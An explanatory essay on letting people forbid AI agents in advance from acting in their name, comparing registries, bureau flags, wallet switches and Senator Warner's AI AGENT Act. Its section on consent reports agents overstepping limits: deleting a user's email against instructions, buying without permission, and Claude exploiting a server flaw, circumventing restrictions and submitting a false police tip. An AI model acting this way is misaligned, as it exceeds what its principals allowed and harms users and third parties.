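# Letting people forbid AI agents in advance from acting in their name

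## What AI agents do in people's names, and what a refusal would cover

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and take actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Meta launched agents for consumers, and people now use them to shop, send email and fill in forms. The person in whose name an agent acts is called the principal, a term lawyers have long used for people who act through human agents such as brokers.

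An advance refusal is a recorded instruction by which a person forbids certain acts in their name until they lift it, either temporarily or permanently. It works only if the bank, lender, shop or other firm that must check for it, called the checking institution, does so before proceeding. Americans already have a similar instrument, the credit freeze, with which a consumer orders a credit bureau not to release their file to new lenders. As of December 2026, no country or company appears to run a registry where individuals can refuse to let AI agents act in their names. A registry is only one way of settling who decides. Lawmakers could instead give people a right to use an agent, leave the matter to banks and shops, or require a signed permission for each task.

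### What Dots and Muse can do

OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), and extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan on 2 December. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. A user might have it watch an internet bill for a price rise, or connect an inbox so that it can check whether a recent purchase has since gone on sale. With the user's permission, a Dot can also fill in website logins from the password manager 1Password or from ChatGPT's own (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). This access matters more for a refusal than any of the errands, because a website will normally treat anyone who enters the right username and password as the customer.

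In the US, a Dot can also buy things through ChatGPT Wallet, which uses a payment token in place of the card details. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so the check on every purchase may not last. Dots will also soon get their own email addresses.

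Meta's agent, Muse, is free for most uses. When Muse launched in the US in September, Meta (2026) said that it could open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and that it would check with the user before "sensitive actions", such as sending an email or making a purchase. Meta did not mention opening an account or accepting a website's terms. A second program, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Users can connect Muse to services such as email, calendars, fitness services and smart-home tools. They set its access to each one, and can let it read their mail without letting it send any. The technology site tbreak notes that where a service has no public interface for other software, Muse can log in through a browser with credentials the user supplies.

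Muse can pay with Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. More than a million businesses accept Link directly. For other businesses, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card limited to the approved purchase. Either way, the user approves the total in the chat.

Muse had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by early November, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). Fewer people use it regularly than have signed up. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal Meta data from a few weeks after the launch, when a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the company's October earnings call that about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it daily.

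Accounts of the shopping figures from that call differ. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈*, reports that more than a quarter of users place orders through Muse, at an average above $200. A Ukrainian report, Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026), instead applies the quarter to people who had already bought something through the agent. On either reading, some users trust Muse with more than small purchases. There seems to be no public count of Dots. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), so a great many people could have a Dot.

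### How an agent comes to act in someone's name

The most familiar worry is that an agent a person chose and connected to their accounts will do something they didn't ask for. Evidence of this from Muse is mild so far. A BBC editor who used it for a week before its British launch on 24 November found some of the replies it wrote embarrassing and its constant requests for permission reassuring but annoying, according to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch*. Users can reduce these requests by giving Muse more freedom in its settings, and people who find them annoying presumably will.

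Asking people to approve an agent's actions protects them less than it seems to. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) gives the example of shoes ordered in the wrong size, where the total can still be exactly what the shopper expected. If the shopper taps "approve", it is hard to say afterwards that the agent acted without authority.

A service the person already uses may also switch on an agent they never went looking for. The nearest example is Dots, which OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists as "enabled by default" on ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations. The example is weak because the customer is the employer, and a Dot that is available to an employee has not yet done anything in that employee's name. A stronger example would be a phone company or a budgeting app that turned on an agent to switch its customers' contracts for them. Firms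 may have a commercial reason to do this. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale.

An impostor can use stolen identity data to have an AI agent act in a victim's name, even if the victim has never used an agent. This is ordinary identity theft with less manual work, and the concern rests more on what agents can already do with forms and browsers than on any documented wave of fraud carried out by agents. None of the safeguards that OpenAI and Meta have built protect the victim, because the request for approval goes to whoever set up the agent. An impostor could also avoid the approval step by running an AI model on their own computer.

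### What a refusal would cover, and who could check

A refusal matters for acts that leave the principal owing something or answerable for something. The three most common are opening an account, accepting a contract and paying. A refusal doesn't need to cover comparing prices, which creates no such obligation.

Opening an account is the easiest action to police, at least where the account involves money. A bank or lender asks for a name, a date of birth and usually an official number before approving an application, so it already has what it would need to check a registry and could easily do so at that point. Many shops, however, require only an email address, which is a poor way to identify a person on a list.

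Checking for a refusal is much harder when an agent accepts a contract. Acceptance can be a click on "I agree", the start of a free trial, or an email telling a landlord yes. Often only the other party to the contract can check, and that may be a small business or a private person with no means of verifying anyone's identity. For loans, insurance and phone contracts, the check could be added to the identity check that the firm already makes, but most website terms involve no identity check.

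Payments pose almost the opposite difficulty, because several firms handle each one: the wallet provider, the card network, the bank that issued the card, and the shop. The bank knows whose money it is and already approves or declines the payment within seconds. Unlike the bank, the wallet provider may know that an agent started the purchase. For example, when Stripe creates a virtual card for Muse, it knows what the card is for.

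A refusal also has to define what it refuses, and the definition already in US law is too wide. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* says it comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law enacted by 52 states and territories, which counts as an electronic agent any program or automated tool that starts an action or answers an electronic record without a person reviewing it. That seems to include a magazine's automatic renewal or a standing order for rent, so a refusal using this definition would stop payments that people want.

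### Blocking the act or blocking the agent

Under a default-deny rule, an institution refuses an act unless it has permission for it. Ordinary commerce mostly works the opposite way. For example, a shop ships goods if it receives a valid card and a plausible address. An advance refusal would apply default-deny to one person, for the acts they had chosen, and the rules for everyone else would stay the same.

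Muse already follows a default-deny rule for purchases, but Meta enforces that rule and cannot apply it to anyone else's agent. *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, by the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher in The Regulatory Review, proposes an "off button" in every shopping agent. People could use it to turn automation off when a purchase carries personal or political meaning, as with a gift or a boycott. Like Meta's rule, the button would not help someone whose name an impostor's agent is using. With a registry, the bank or shop applies the rule to every agent's request.

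A refusal can be a block on the act, which stops an act such as opening an account whoever attempts it, or a block on the agent, which stops the act only when an AI agent attempts it. Only the second requires the bank or shop to find out whether an AI agent is making the attempt.

When a person blocks an act altogether, such as taking out a mortgage, the institution that checks for the block needs to know only whose name is on the application. It refuses any application in that name, whether it comes from an AI agent, a human impostor or the person themselves. The person therefore has to lift the block before applying, which is a small nuisance for a mortgage but would be too much trouble for buying groceries.

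Blocking the agent leaves the principal free to act, but someone has to recognise the agent, and how hard that is depends on how the agent presents itself. Among the several designs Consumer Reports distinguishes is "full authentication", in which the agent uses the principal's own login and permissions. The website needs no new technology for this, but it has little besides behaviour, such as typing speed, to distinguish the agent from the principal. In the intermediary design, the agent has its own identity and carries a token showing what the principal has allowed. A firm could recognise that agent easily, but Consumer Reports expects the necessary standards to take much time and coordination. Dots and Muse both use the principal's own logins for at least some of their work.

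Firms already recognise some agents. Amazon blocks Muse from its shop, while Shopify lets it check out (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*). CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that large US banks have detected agents inside customers' accounts. The blocks are the firms' own, and Amazon's applies whatever the individual customer wants. Recognition is also far from settled. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) tells websites to make sure they do not block agents by accident, and says that payment and risk systems need to recognise legitimate purchases by agents. OpenAI has good reason to help them do so, while an impostor has good reason to avoid being recognised.

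### An invented case

Suppose a registry exists and firms must check it. Denise Kowal, an invented person, is 58 and does the billing for a dental practice in Ohio. She uses Muse to compare prices and wants to continue. She registers a block on the act for new bank and credit accounts, because she opens one only every five years or so. She registers a block on the agent for contracts and payments, because she accepts terms and pays for things herself all the time.

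Suppose also that Meta has by then let users waive approval for purchases, and that Denise has done so without much thought. She asks Muse to find a washing machine, and it buys one for $640. If it pays with a virtual card from Stripe, Stripe knows that the buyer is an agent and can refuse the payment. If it logs in as Denise at a shop that has her card on file, the purchase looks to the shop and her bank like Denise's own, so her refusal may well not stop it.

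Some weeks later her budgeting app switches on an agent that moves customers to cheaper electricity, and the agent accepts a two-year contract for her. The electricity supplier may not know that software filled in the form, but the app company does, because it runs the agent. Whether the refusal works therefore depends on who has a duty to check for it. If the law puts that duty on the app company as well as the supplier, the check doesn't depend on anyone detecting the agent.

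Then someone buys Denise's Social Security number and sets an agent to apply for credit cards at thirty lenders in one night. Each lender looks up her name, finds the block on new accounts and stops, without having to work out who or what sent the application. If she had blocked only AI agents, each lender would have had to detect that the applicant was software posing as her. The impostor's best remaining option is to pose as Denise and lift the block, so the registry would have to check the identity of anyone lifting a block at least as carefully as a lender does when it opens an account.

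## The case for a personal refusal registry

A supporter of a registry would say that Denise should be able to refuse once, in advance, and that every bank and supplier should have to respect her refusal. She should not have to discover thirty credit card applications, or argue with an electricity supplier about a contract she never saw. Nobody appears to have made this case in full for AI agents, so it has to be assembled from narrower proposals about consumers' own agents, people's faces and voices, and the sale of personal data.

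### Who has proposed what

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier came closest in 2025, with a list of eight consumer rights in *A Modern Consumer Bill of Rights in the Age of AI*, published in The Regulatory Review. One of them, the "Right to Restrictions", would let people set budgets for their agents and forbid them to make certain agreements without explicit consent. Frazier puts the duties mainly on the companies that develop and deploy AI for consumers. The right could have stopped Muse from buying Denise's $640 washing machine if she had set a lower budget. It would not help her against an impostor, because she could restrict only her own agents. Frazier does not oppose agents, and the same list includes a right to appoint one as a proxy.

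The Human Consent Registry looks more like the registry Denise would need, but it covers how AI systems use a person's identity. RSL Media, a nonprofit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett, launched it at the European Parliament in June, according to The Next Web (2026). Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness* explains that people in the US and the EU can create a record that prohibits AI systems from using their identity, permits it, or permits it on terms. "Identity" here means name, image, likeness, voice, movement and other personal attributes. RSL Media plans to add creative works, characters and trademarks, the other categories that Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) lists in the underlying standard. None of these categories covers transactions, so a person could prohibit every use listed and still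 have recorded no objection to an agent opening a bank account in their name. Gizmodo also found no method of making AI companies comply.

Officials have proposed other measures. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents, not of people who refuse them, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Law360's *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access* reports that Washington State's Attorney General has recommended that organisations using AI tell residents after an agent has gained access to their personal information without authorisation. A bipartisan bill in Congress would make AI web crawlers disclose their identity and purpose, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). A similar rule for agents that shop and sign contracts would make a block on them much easier to enforce.

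Consumer groups disagree about AI agents in general. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls them a "dream scenario for surveillance pricing", the practice of using personal data to set what each customer pays. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* asks how an agent can serve its user if the company controlling it profits from surveillance or from charging tolls. Consumer Reports wants people to have personal agents that negotiate for them and make binding deals. Distrust of agents is a reason to want a way to refuse them, but it does not amount to proposing a registry.

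### Consent before the act

A registry lets people who don't want an agent to buy anything rely on the bank or shop to refuse the purchase, rather than on the agent to obey. The case for a registry is therefore stronger if agents often disobey.

AI agents sometimes act against their users' instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. It started deleting messages, and she had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone. The software had apparently lost her instruction when it condensed a large inbox to fit the model's working memory. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes the incident and also reports a study by researchers at Northeastern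 University and Carnegie Mellon. Across thousands of test runs, agents went beyond the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of cases. The rate in everyday shopping could be far lower, but with more than 11 million people signed up to Muse alone, it would still produce many unwanted purchases.

There are already a few stories of AI agents buying things without permission. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) describes a woman who wanted an agent to find, but not buy, a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent ordered one without the usual confirmation and paid for it from her refund.

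The most detailed evidence comes from an October report by the AI company Anthropic, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes what its Claude models did on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own browsing tool, and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic attributes most of this to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

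In the best-known case, the problem may have been a gap in the instructions rather than persistence. Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and perform them. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model submitted an invented sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give out personal details or send anything that could do damage. It had not ruled out submitting forms. A consumer typing instructions on a phone could easily leave a similar gap, since specialists testing their own model did.

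Claude submitted the false tip on 18 July. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October, when they found it in their records, marked as spam. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that a test model had also submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them.

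The incidents happened in tests and internal work, so no consumer ended up with a debt, and Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. But they show that an agent can send a form nobody wanted sent, and that the organisation receiving it may not notice anything unusual. A registry would help only where the recipient has to look up a name before acting. A bank could do that, but a police tip line could not, because it may want anonymous tips.

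### Why undoing costs more than refusing

A lender can refuse an unauthorized application after one registry lookup. If it lends the money instead, the victim has to discover the debt, prove that they never applied, and get the lender and the credit bureaus to correct their records.

This argument is strong for a loan, fairly strong for a two-year electricity contract, and weak for a swimsuit, because the customer can send it back. So it supports refusals for accounts, credit and long contracts, but does little to justify a check on every small payment.

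Better records would be of limited help. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard for purchases by agents, creates records that can show, in a dispute over a transaction, what information each party had. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that this doesn't help when the agent buys something its user didn't approve. The user may still have to get the money back, even knowing exactly what happened.

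### One refusal for every institution

Someone who had to refuse separately at every bank, lender and phone company could never reach them all, and an impostor would need only one they had missed. Frazier makes a similar argument about privacy. A proposed "Right to One and Done Privacy Settings" would let people choose their preferences once, for instance when they buy a phone, and have them apply to every app.

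California already has a rule of this kind for personal data. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a business that sells or shares personal data must accept an opt-out preference signal as a valid opt-out. A browser can send this signal automatically to each website its user visits. The business may not require more information than is needed to send the signal. If the customer has separately allowed that business to sell their data, it must still honor the signal, although it may point out the conflict.

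This is a useful precedent for making one refusal count everywhere, but lawmakers could not simply copy the mechanism. The signal applies to a browser or device, and to the person using it only if the business knows who that person is. It would not stop an impostor, who would be using a different browser. A refusal to open accounts would have to attach to a name and an official number, so somebody would have to keep a list of people.

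Telling their agents what not to do would not be enough to protect people either. Rijo (2026), in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing*, notes that MCP and A2A, two protocols through which agents connect to tools and to each other, have no field for privacy preferences. An opt-out given to one agent may therefore be lost when that agent passes the task to another, and an instruction not to sign contracts could be lost in the same way. This loss would matter less if the firm dealing with the last agent had to check for a refusal itself.

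### People who never use agents

Jennah Haque, a Bloomberg reporter, received a welcome package from a medical college in Tampa that she had never applied to. Someone had submitted 13 college applications in her name, along with several requests for financial aid. Together, these could have unlocked more than $50,000 in student loans. Her name, date of birth, address and Social Security number were correct, and the only error was the high school, which was listed as one in Alabama.

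The Decoder's *Generative AI turns identity theft into an industrial-scale operation*, which summarises Haque's investigation, describes how agents divide up the work. Some search criminal marketplaces for personal data, others contact several banks at once under different identities, and others fill in long government forms. A financial aid employee told Haque that submitting so many college applications so quickly would be nearly impossible without AI.

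That is good evidence that thieves have the method, but weaker evidence of how often they use it. An executive at the credit bureau Experian says that AI was involved in 40% of the 5,000 data breaches his team handled in a year, but that figure covers breaches, not applications made in someone's name. TransUnion's head of US fraud puts global fraud losses at more than $534 billion a year but does not say how much of that involves AI. Both companies sell protection against fraud, so they have some interest in reporting large numbers.

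People who never use an agent get none of the convenience and can still end up writing to 13 colleges. It seems unfair to expect them to protect themselves by studying a technology they have avoided. Their best protection, though, is a block on the act, which doesn't have to mention AI. AI strengthens the case for such a block mainly by reducing the effort each attempt takes.

### Three designs

The simplest design puts a flag on a file that a credit bureau or identity bureau already holds. Denise proves her identity to the bureau and asks it to flag her file against new accounts. When a lender gets an application in her name, it requests the file as it does today, sees the flag, and has to decline. When Denise wants a car loan, she proves her identity again and lifts the flag for a week, or for one named lender, and the bureau then restores it automatically. The US has three large credit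 bureaus, so she has to do this three times unless the law makes them share the flag. The bureau can tell that a lender has asked about Denise, but not who or what filled in the form, so the flag has to block new accounts whether a person or an AI agent applies.

A central register would take more work to set up, because firms would have to query it even when they had no other reason to look the person up. Brazil and South Korea already make banks check something similar before opening certain accounts. Denise logs in with a verified identity and picks the acts she wants to refuse, such as new accounts, loans and phone contracts. For each one, she chooses whether to block everybody or only AI agents. Before a firm on the legal list goes ahead with such an act, it sends the register her name and official number and gets back only what it needs to comply. If she has blocked the act, the firm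 refuses and the register tells her about the attempt the same day. To lift the block, she logs in again and names a firm or a period. An impostor will try to lift it too, so the register should also alert her old phone number whenever someone changes her contact details.

RSL Media's Human Consent Registry offers a partial model. Computer Weekly's *Free utility tool stipulates how AI uses human name, image, likeness* describes four steps: people register and verify their identity, they declare what they permit, the registry encodes those permissions as signals that software can read, and AI systems verify permission before using someone's likeness. A registry for transactions could copy the first three steps. But an impostor's agent has no reason to check whether its victim objects, so the bank or shop would have to check instead. The registry's data would also be worth stealing. Gizmodo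 warns that even RSL Media's registry involves giving a lot of personal data to a third party.

The remaining design is a switch at each bank, card or digital wallet. Denise opens the app for Link, the wallet that Muse uses, and turns off purchases by agents. The next time Muse requests a virtual card, Stripe checks her setting and issues none. Her bank could offer the same switch for payments that it recognises as coming from agents. Denise lifts the refusal by changing the setting back, but an agent that can log in as her might be able to do that too. The app should therefore first ask for something the agent cannot supply, such as a fingerprint.

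The switch avoids one problem that worries banks. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. If Denise has refused all payments by agents, the bank needs to know only that an agent is paying, not what she told Muse about washing machines.

The designs could stop different things:

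| Design | An agent the person chose | An agent a service switched on | An impostor's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at a bureau | New credit, and other contracts where the firm checks the file | The same | The same, unless the impostor lifts the flag |
| Central register | Any listed act, at firms that must check | The same, especially if the service must check too | Any listed act, unless the impostor lifts the block |
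| Switch at a bank, card or wallet | Payments, if the firm recognises the agent | The same | Payments from the victim's existing accounts, if the firm recognises the agent |

A flag at a credit bureau would probably not have stopped the student loans sought in Haque's name, because most federal student loans in the US involve no credit check. A central register could have stopped them if the law had required colleges or the federal student aid office to check it.

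A switch at one firm is nearly useless against an impostor who opens accounts, since they can go to a bank where the victim has never been a customer. The register covers the most, but using it for payments would require a query for every purchase. It probably makes sense to use a register for accounts, loans and long contracts, and switches for payments. One refusal would then cover the acts that are hardest to undo, and people would have to set the others firm by firm.

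### Doesn't fraud law already cover this?

The obvious objection is that unauthorised acts are already illegal. Borrowing money in someone else's name is a crime, and the victim generally doesn't owe the debt. In the US, federal law also limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. Lenders and card issuers therefore bear much of the loss, which gives them a reason to catch impostors. On this view, a registry would add cost and inconvenience while forbidding only what is already illegal.

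The reply is that these rules mostly operate afterwards. Courts and banks use them to decide who should pay once somebody has noticed the problem, and Haque noticed because of a polo shirt. The threat of prosecution also does little to deter a thief who is abroad or hard for the police to find. A check before the account opens works even if nobody catches the thief.

Fraud law is also a poor fit for the agent that Denise chose herself. She gave Muse access to her accounts, so it did not steal her identity, but it went further than she wanted. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections in this situation "murky". To get her money back, Denise might have to show what she had and hadn't allowed, using chat messages that the shop never saw. A dated refusal would be much better evidence, even if a court still had to decide whether it released her from the contract.

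The reply is weaker for ordinary credit fraud in the US, because a credit freeze is free and already blocks much of it in advance. The case for a new registry would have to rest mainly on what a freeze misses, such as student aid and the many contracts that people can sign without a credit check.

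## The case for a right to use an agent

Denise wants to keep using Muse to compare prices, but a registry would not help her when a shop refuses to deal with Muse, as Amazon does. People who favour a right to use an agent start from this problem. They hold that anyone entitled to do something online should normally be free to have an agent do it, and that a firm needs a good reason to block the agent.

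### Why blocking an agent might need a reason

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues argue for this right at length in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026). A customer with an account at a shop may search it, fill a basket and pay. If she sends an agent instead, they argue, it uses only the permission she already has, so a shop that blocks the agent is blocking her. They compare the agent to a relative who decides for an incapacitated patient and, in doing so, exercises the patient's authority.

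One objection is that websites may stop customers from lending their accounts to other people, so they should also be able to stop customers from lending them to software. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend who borrows a login gets something they would otherwise have to pay for, whereas the software was never going to be a customer. They think an agent is more like a browser, and website owners shouldn't care which browser their visitors choose.

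Both replies work better for reading a website than for buying from it. The company behind an agent can profit from the sale of a washing machine, as Meta plans to with Muse, even if the software has no use for one. An agent can also choose which machine to buy, which a browser doesn't do. If it chooses badly, the shop has to handle the return and the bank may have to handle a dispute, so both have some reason to care what their customers send.

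Under what Pattison and colleagues call proportional restriction, a firm may still limit agents if the limit serves its stated aim, no milder measure would work, and the harms don't outweigh the benefits. It may do so to prevent fraud, reduce server load, protect other people's privacy or keep certain places, such as support groups, for humans, but not to protect its competitive position. Platforms have told the researchers that an agent handling one request can generate 20 times as much traffic as a human. A site with that problem could limit the number of requests or charge for them, but it could not ban every agent.

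Agents would also have to identify themselves and the person who authorised them. Otherwise a right of access for Denise's agent would let in programs that copy websites to train AI models. By one estimate, those programs produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025.

US law does not give people this right. Amazon has sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shopped on Amazon for its users, and Pattison and colleagues think the early rulings point toward a test that would require permission from both the user and the platform. The Supreme Court has also held that firms have no general duty to help their rivals. The researchers accept that this is the law and want legislators to change it.

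### Who should hold the veto

Zhang and Xu's *Delegation Rights* (2026) treats the same question as one of bargaining power. It describes a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let software use the account for her. She can withdraw this permission at any time, and the software can never do more than she could do herself. The right covers only how she uses an account she already has, so it doesn't entitle her to a new one.

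In one economic model, a user, an agent company and a platform each invest before knowing what the others will do. Suppose a start-up spends a year making its agent work well at one large marketplace. The marketplace can then threaten to block the agent unless the start-up hands over a share of the revenue. Economists call this hold-up. A start-up that expects this will invest less, and so will users who would have to spend time setting the agent up.

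Letting the user decide reduces hold-up, but it also leads the agent company to spend too little on safety, because the company bears only part of the harm if its agent leaks other people's data or overloads the site. Zhang and Xu therefore prefer "certified delegation", which gives an agent protected access if it meets standards the platform can verify, such as clear authorisation, good records and limits on its requests. The platform may refuse any other agent.

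In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification wastes less value than giving either side full control. But they chose the numbers for illustration, so the results don't show how large the gain would be in practice. They also think the best answer depends on the case, and that platform control looks better where security or the privacy of third parties matters most, as on a social network that holds data about each user's friends.

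### Why consumers have so little help

In *Consumer Agents*, the law professor Van Loo notes that Congress in the 1930s strengthened unions, which bargain for workers, and regulated the brokers and advisers who act for investors, but its 1938 consumer law dealt only with buyers and sellers. Van Loo suggests that this was partly because few people had anyone to shop for them. Paying someone to visit stores and compare prices would usually have cost more than it saved, whereas an AI agent can compare prices cheaply enough to be worth using for groceries.

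Firms can still shut such helpers out. The app Block Party let Twitter users press one button to block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. It closed after Twitter ended its free access. Van Loo wants the law to give helpers access where firms obstruct them. A right to use an agent is also much less useful if the agent secretly works for the seller, and Van Loo wants the law to ensure that helpers are loyal, for instance by imposing a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interests first.

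### What the AI AGENT Act would do

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act attempts both. Its full name is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act. Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill builds on the draft and includes a right to delegate, separate duties for platforms and agents, and a register run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

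The June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, from Senator Warner's office, gives each user of a large online platform the right to designate one or more "custodial user agents". The user must expressly authorise these software agents, within limits, and can revoke the authorisation. The agents may manage the user's interactions, purchases, posts and account settings on the same terms as the user. People who run an agent for themselves count as its provider, so they would have to register too.

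The draft covers platforms that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, including those for social media, online shopping, personal finance and AI services. A marketplace the size of Amazon would have to admit Denise's agent, but a small shop or her local electricity supplier would not.

Covered platforms must maintain an interface that agents can use on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. They may set security standards and charge for heavy use in proportion to its cost and risk. A platform that rejects an agent for failing those standards must report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider can appeal. If the platform connects its own competing agent to its services, it must offer rivals an equivalent connection.

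Providers must register with the FTC before their agents use the interface. The FTC may let them register by attesting that they comply. The FTC or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft is unclear about whether an agent could start work before the evaluation is finished. The FTC would remove providers that break the rules.

The duties on agents are strict, and users cannot waive them, even by agreeing to terms of service. An agent must:

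- protect the user's data, and not use it for advertising or sell it
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense or causing harm it could reasonably foresee
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records that the user can see
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and only if that agent has the same duties.

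The last of these would help with the problem that an instruction can disappear when one agent hands a task to another.

Denise would grant permission by naming her agent to the marketplace, which would check that the request came from her. She would withdraw it through a simple method that also promptly notified the marketplace. The FTC would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules for both steps, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop the technical standards. Oddly, the draft would allow but not require a platform to shut out an agent whose user has withdrawn consent. An agent that carried on would be violating its own duties, but the user would be safer if the platform also had to block it.

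Breaking the Act would count as breaking an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, and the FTC would treat each affected user as a separate violation when calculating fines.

### A register of providers, not of refusals

The FTC's list would contain companies that offer agents and individuals who run their own, but not people who want no agent acting for them. A user can revoke permission she has given, but the draft gives her no way to record in advance that she will never give any.

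At a covered platform, this matters less than it might seem, because an agent using the official interface needs the user's authorisation, so someone who has authorised no agent has in effect refused them all. But this requirement does not protect users at smaller firms or from agents that avoid the interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. Dots and Muse can both do some work through the user's own logins.

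It would do even less about an impostor opening accounts, because the right belongs to a platform's existing users. The FTC would lead a working group on harm to businesses and the government from agents acting through fraud, misuse or mistake, but the group would develop proposals.

### Status and criticisms

The bill has one listed sponsor, Warner, a Democrat, and was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It appears to have gone no further as of December 2026.

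The bill leaves open who pays when an authorised agent does something unauthorised. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than they expected. Senators discussed liability for agents at a hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the Republican Josh Hawley is planning a separate bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents. That bill might not settle the question either, because an overpriced hotel booking is very different from an attack.

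In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) welcomes the aims of the June draft but doubts that the technology is ready. Goodman notes that nobody can yet reliably explain why an agent did what it did, and that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the one responsible. Goodman doesn't think this is fatal, because the government could push the industry to develop better auditing. Until auditing improves, Denise could learn from the required records that Muse bought a washing machine, but perhaps not whether it was favouring a seller.

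The duty of loyalty has a similar weakness. Shoppers care about price, quality, ethics, status and taste, and an agent often has to guess how they weigh these. Goodman argues that it may be hard to distinguish an honest wrong guess from self-dealing. I think this is the more serious problem, because better records alone would not solve it.

The FTC is also less independent than it used to be. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. Goodman worries most about the register, because an agency under political pressure would decide which companies' agents may operate. A registry of refusals would carry less of this risk if officials only recorded people's requests and could not approve or reject them.

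Goodman's last point applies to any right to use an agent, however well Congress drafts it. Shopping makes people weigh price against quality and ethics, and sometimes change their minds about what they want. Someone who leaves all their shopping to a faithful agent may lose some of their ability to do this. Goodman presents this as a limit of consumer law rather than a fault in the draft. It is also a reasonable ground for refusing agents, even ones that work perfectly.

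### Does a right to use an agent rule out a refusal?

A right to appoint an agent does not oblige anyone to appoint one. Denise uses the same authority whether she tells a shop to accept Muse or to refuse it. The medical comparison supports this, because patients in many places can both name a relative to decide for them and refuse particular treatments in advance.

The two proposals also overlap less than they seem to. Warner's bill and the delegation right proposed by Zhang and Xu apply to accounts people already have. The case for a registry is strongest for new accounts, loans and long contracts, often with firms the person has never used. Denise could block all new credit in her name and still have a legal right to send Muse to a marketplace where she is a customer.

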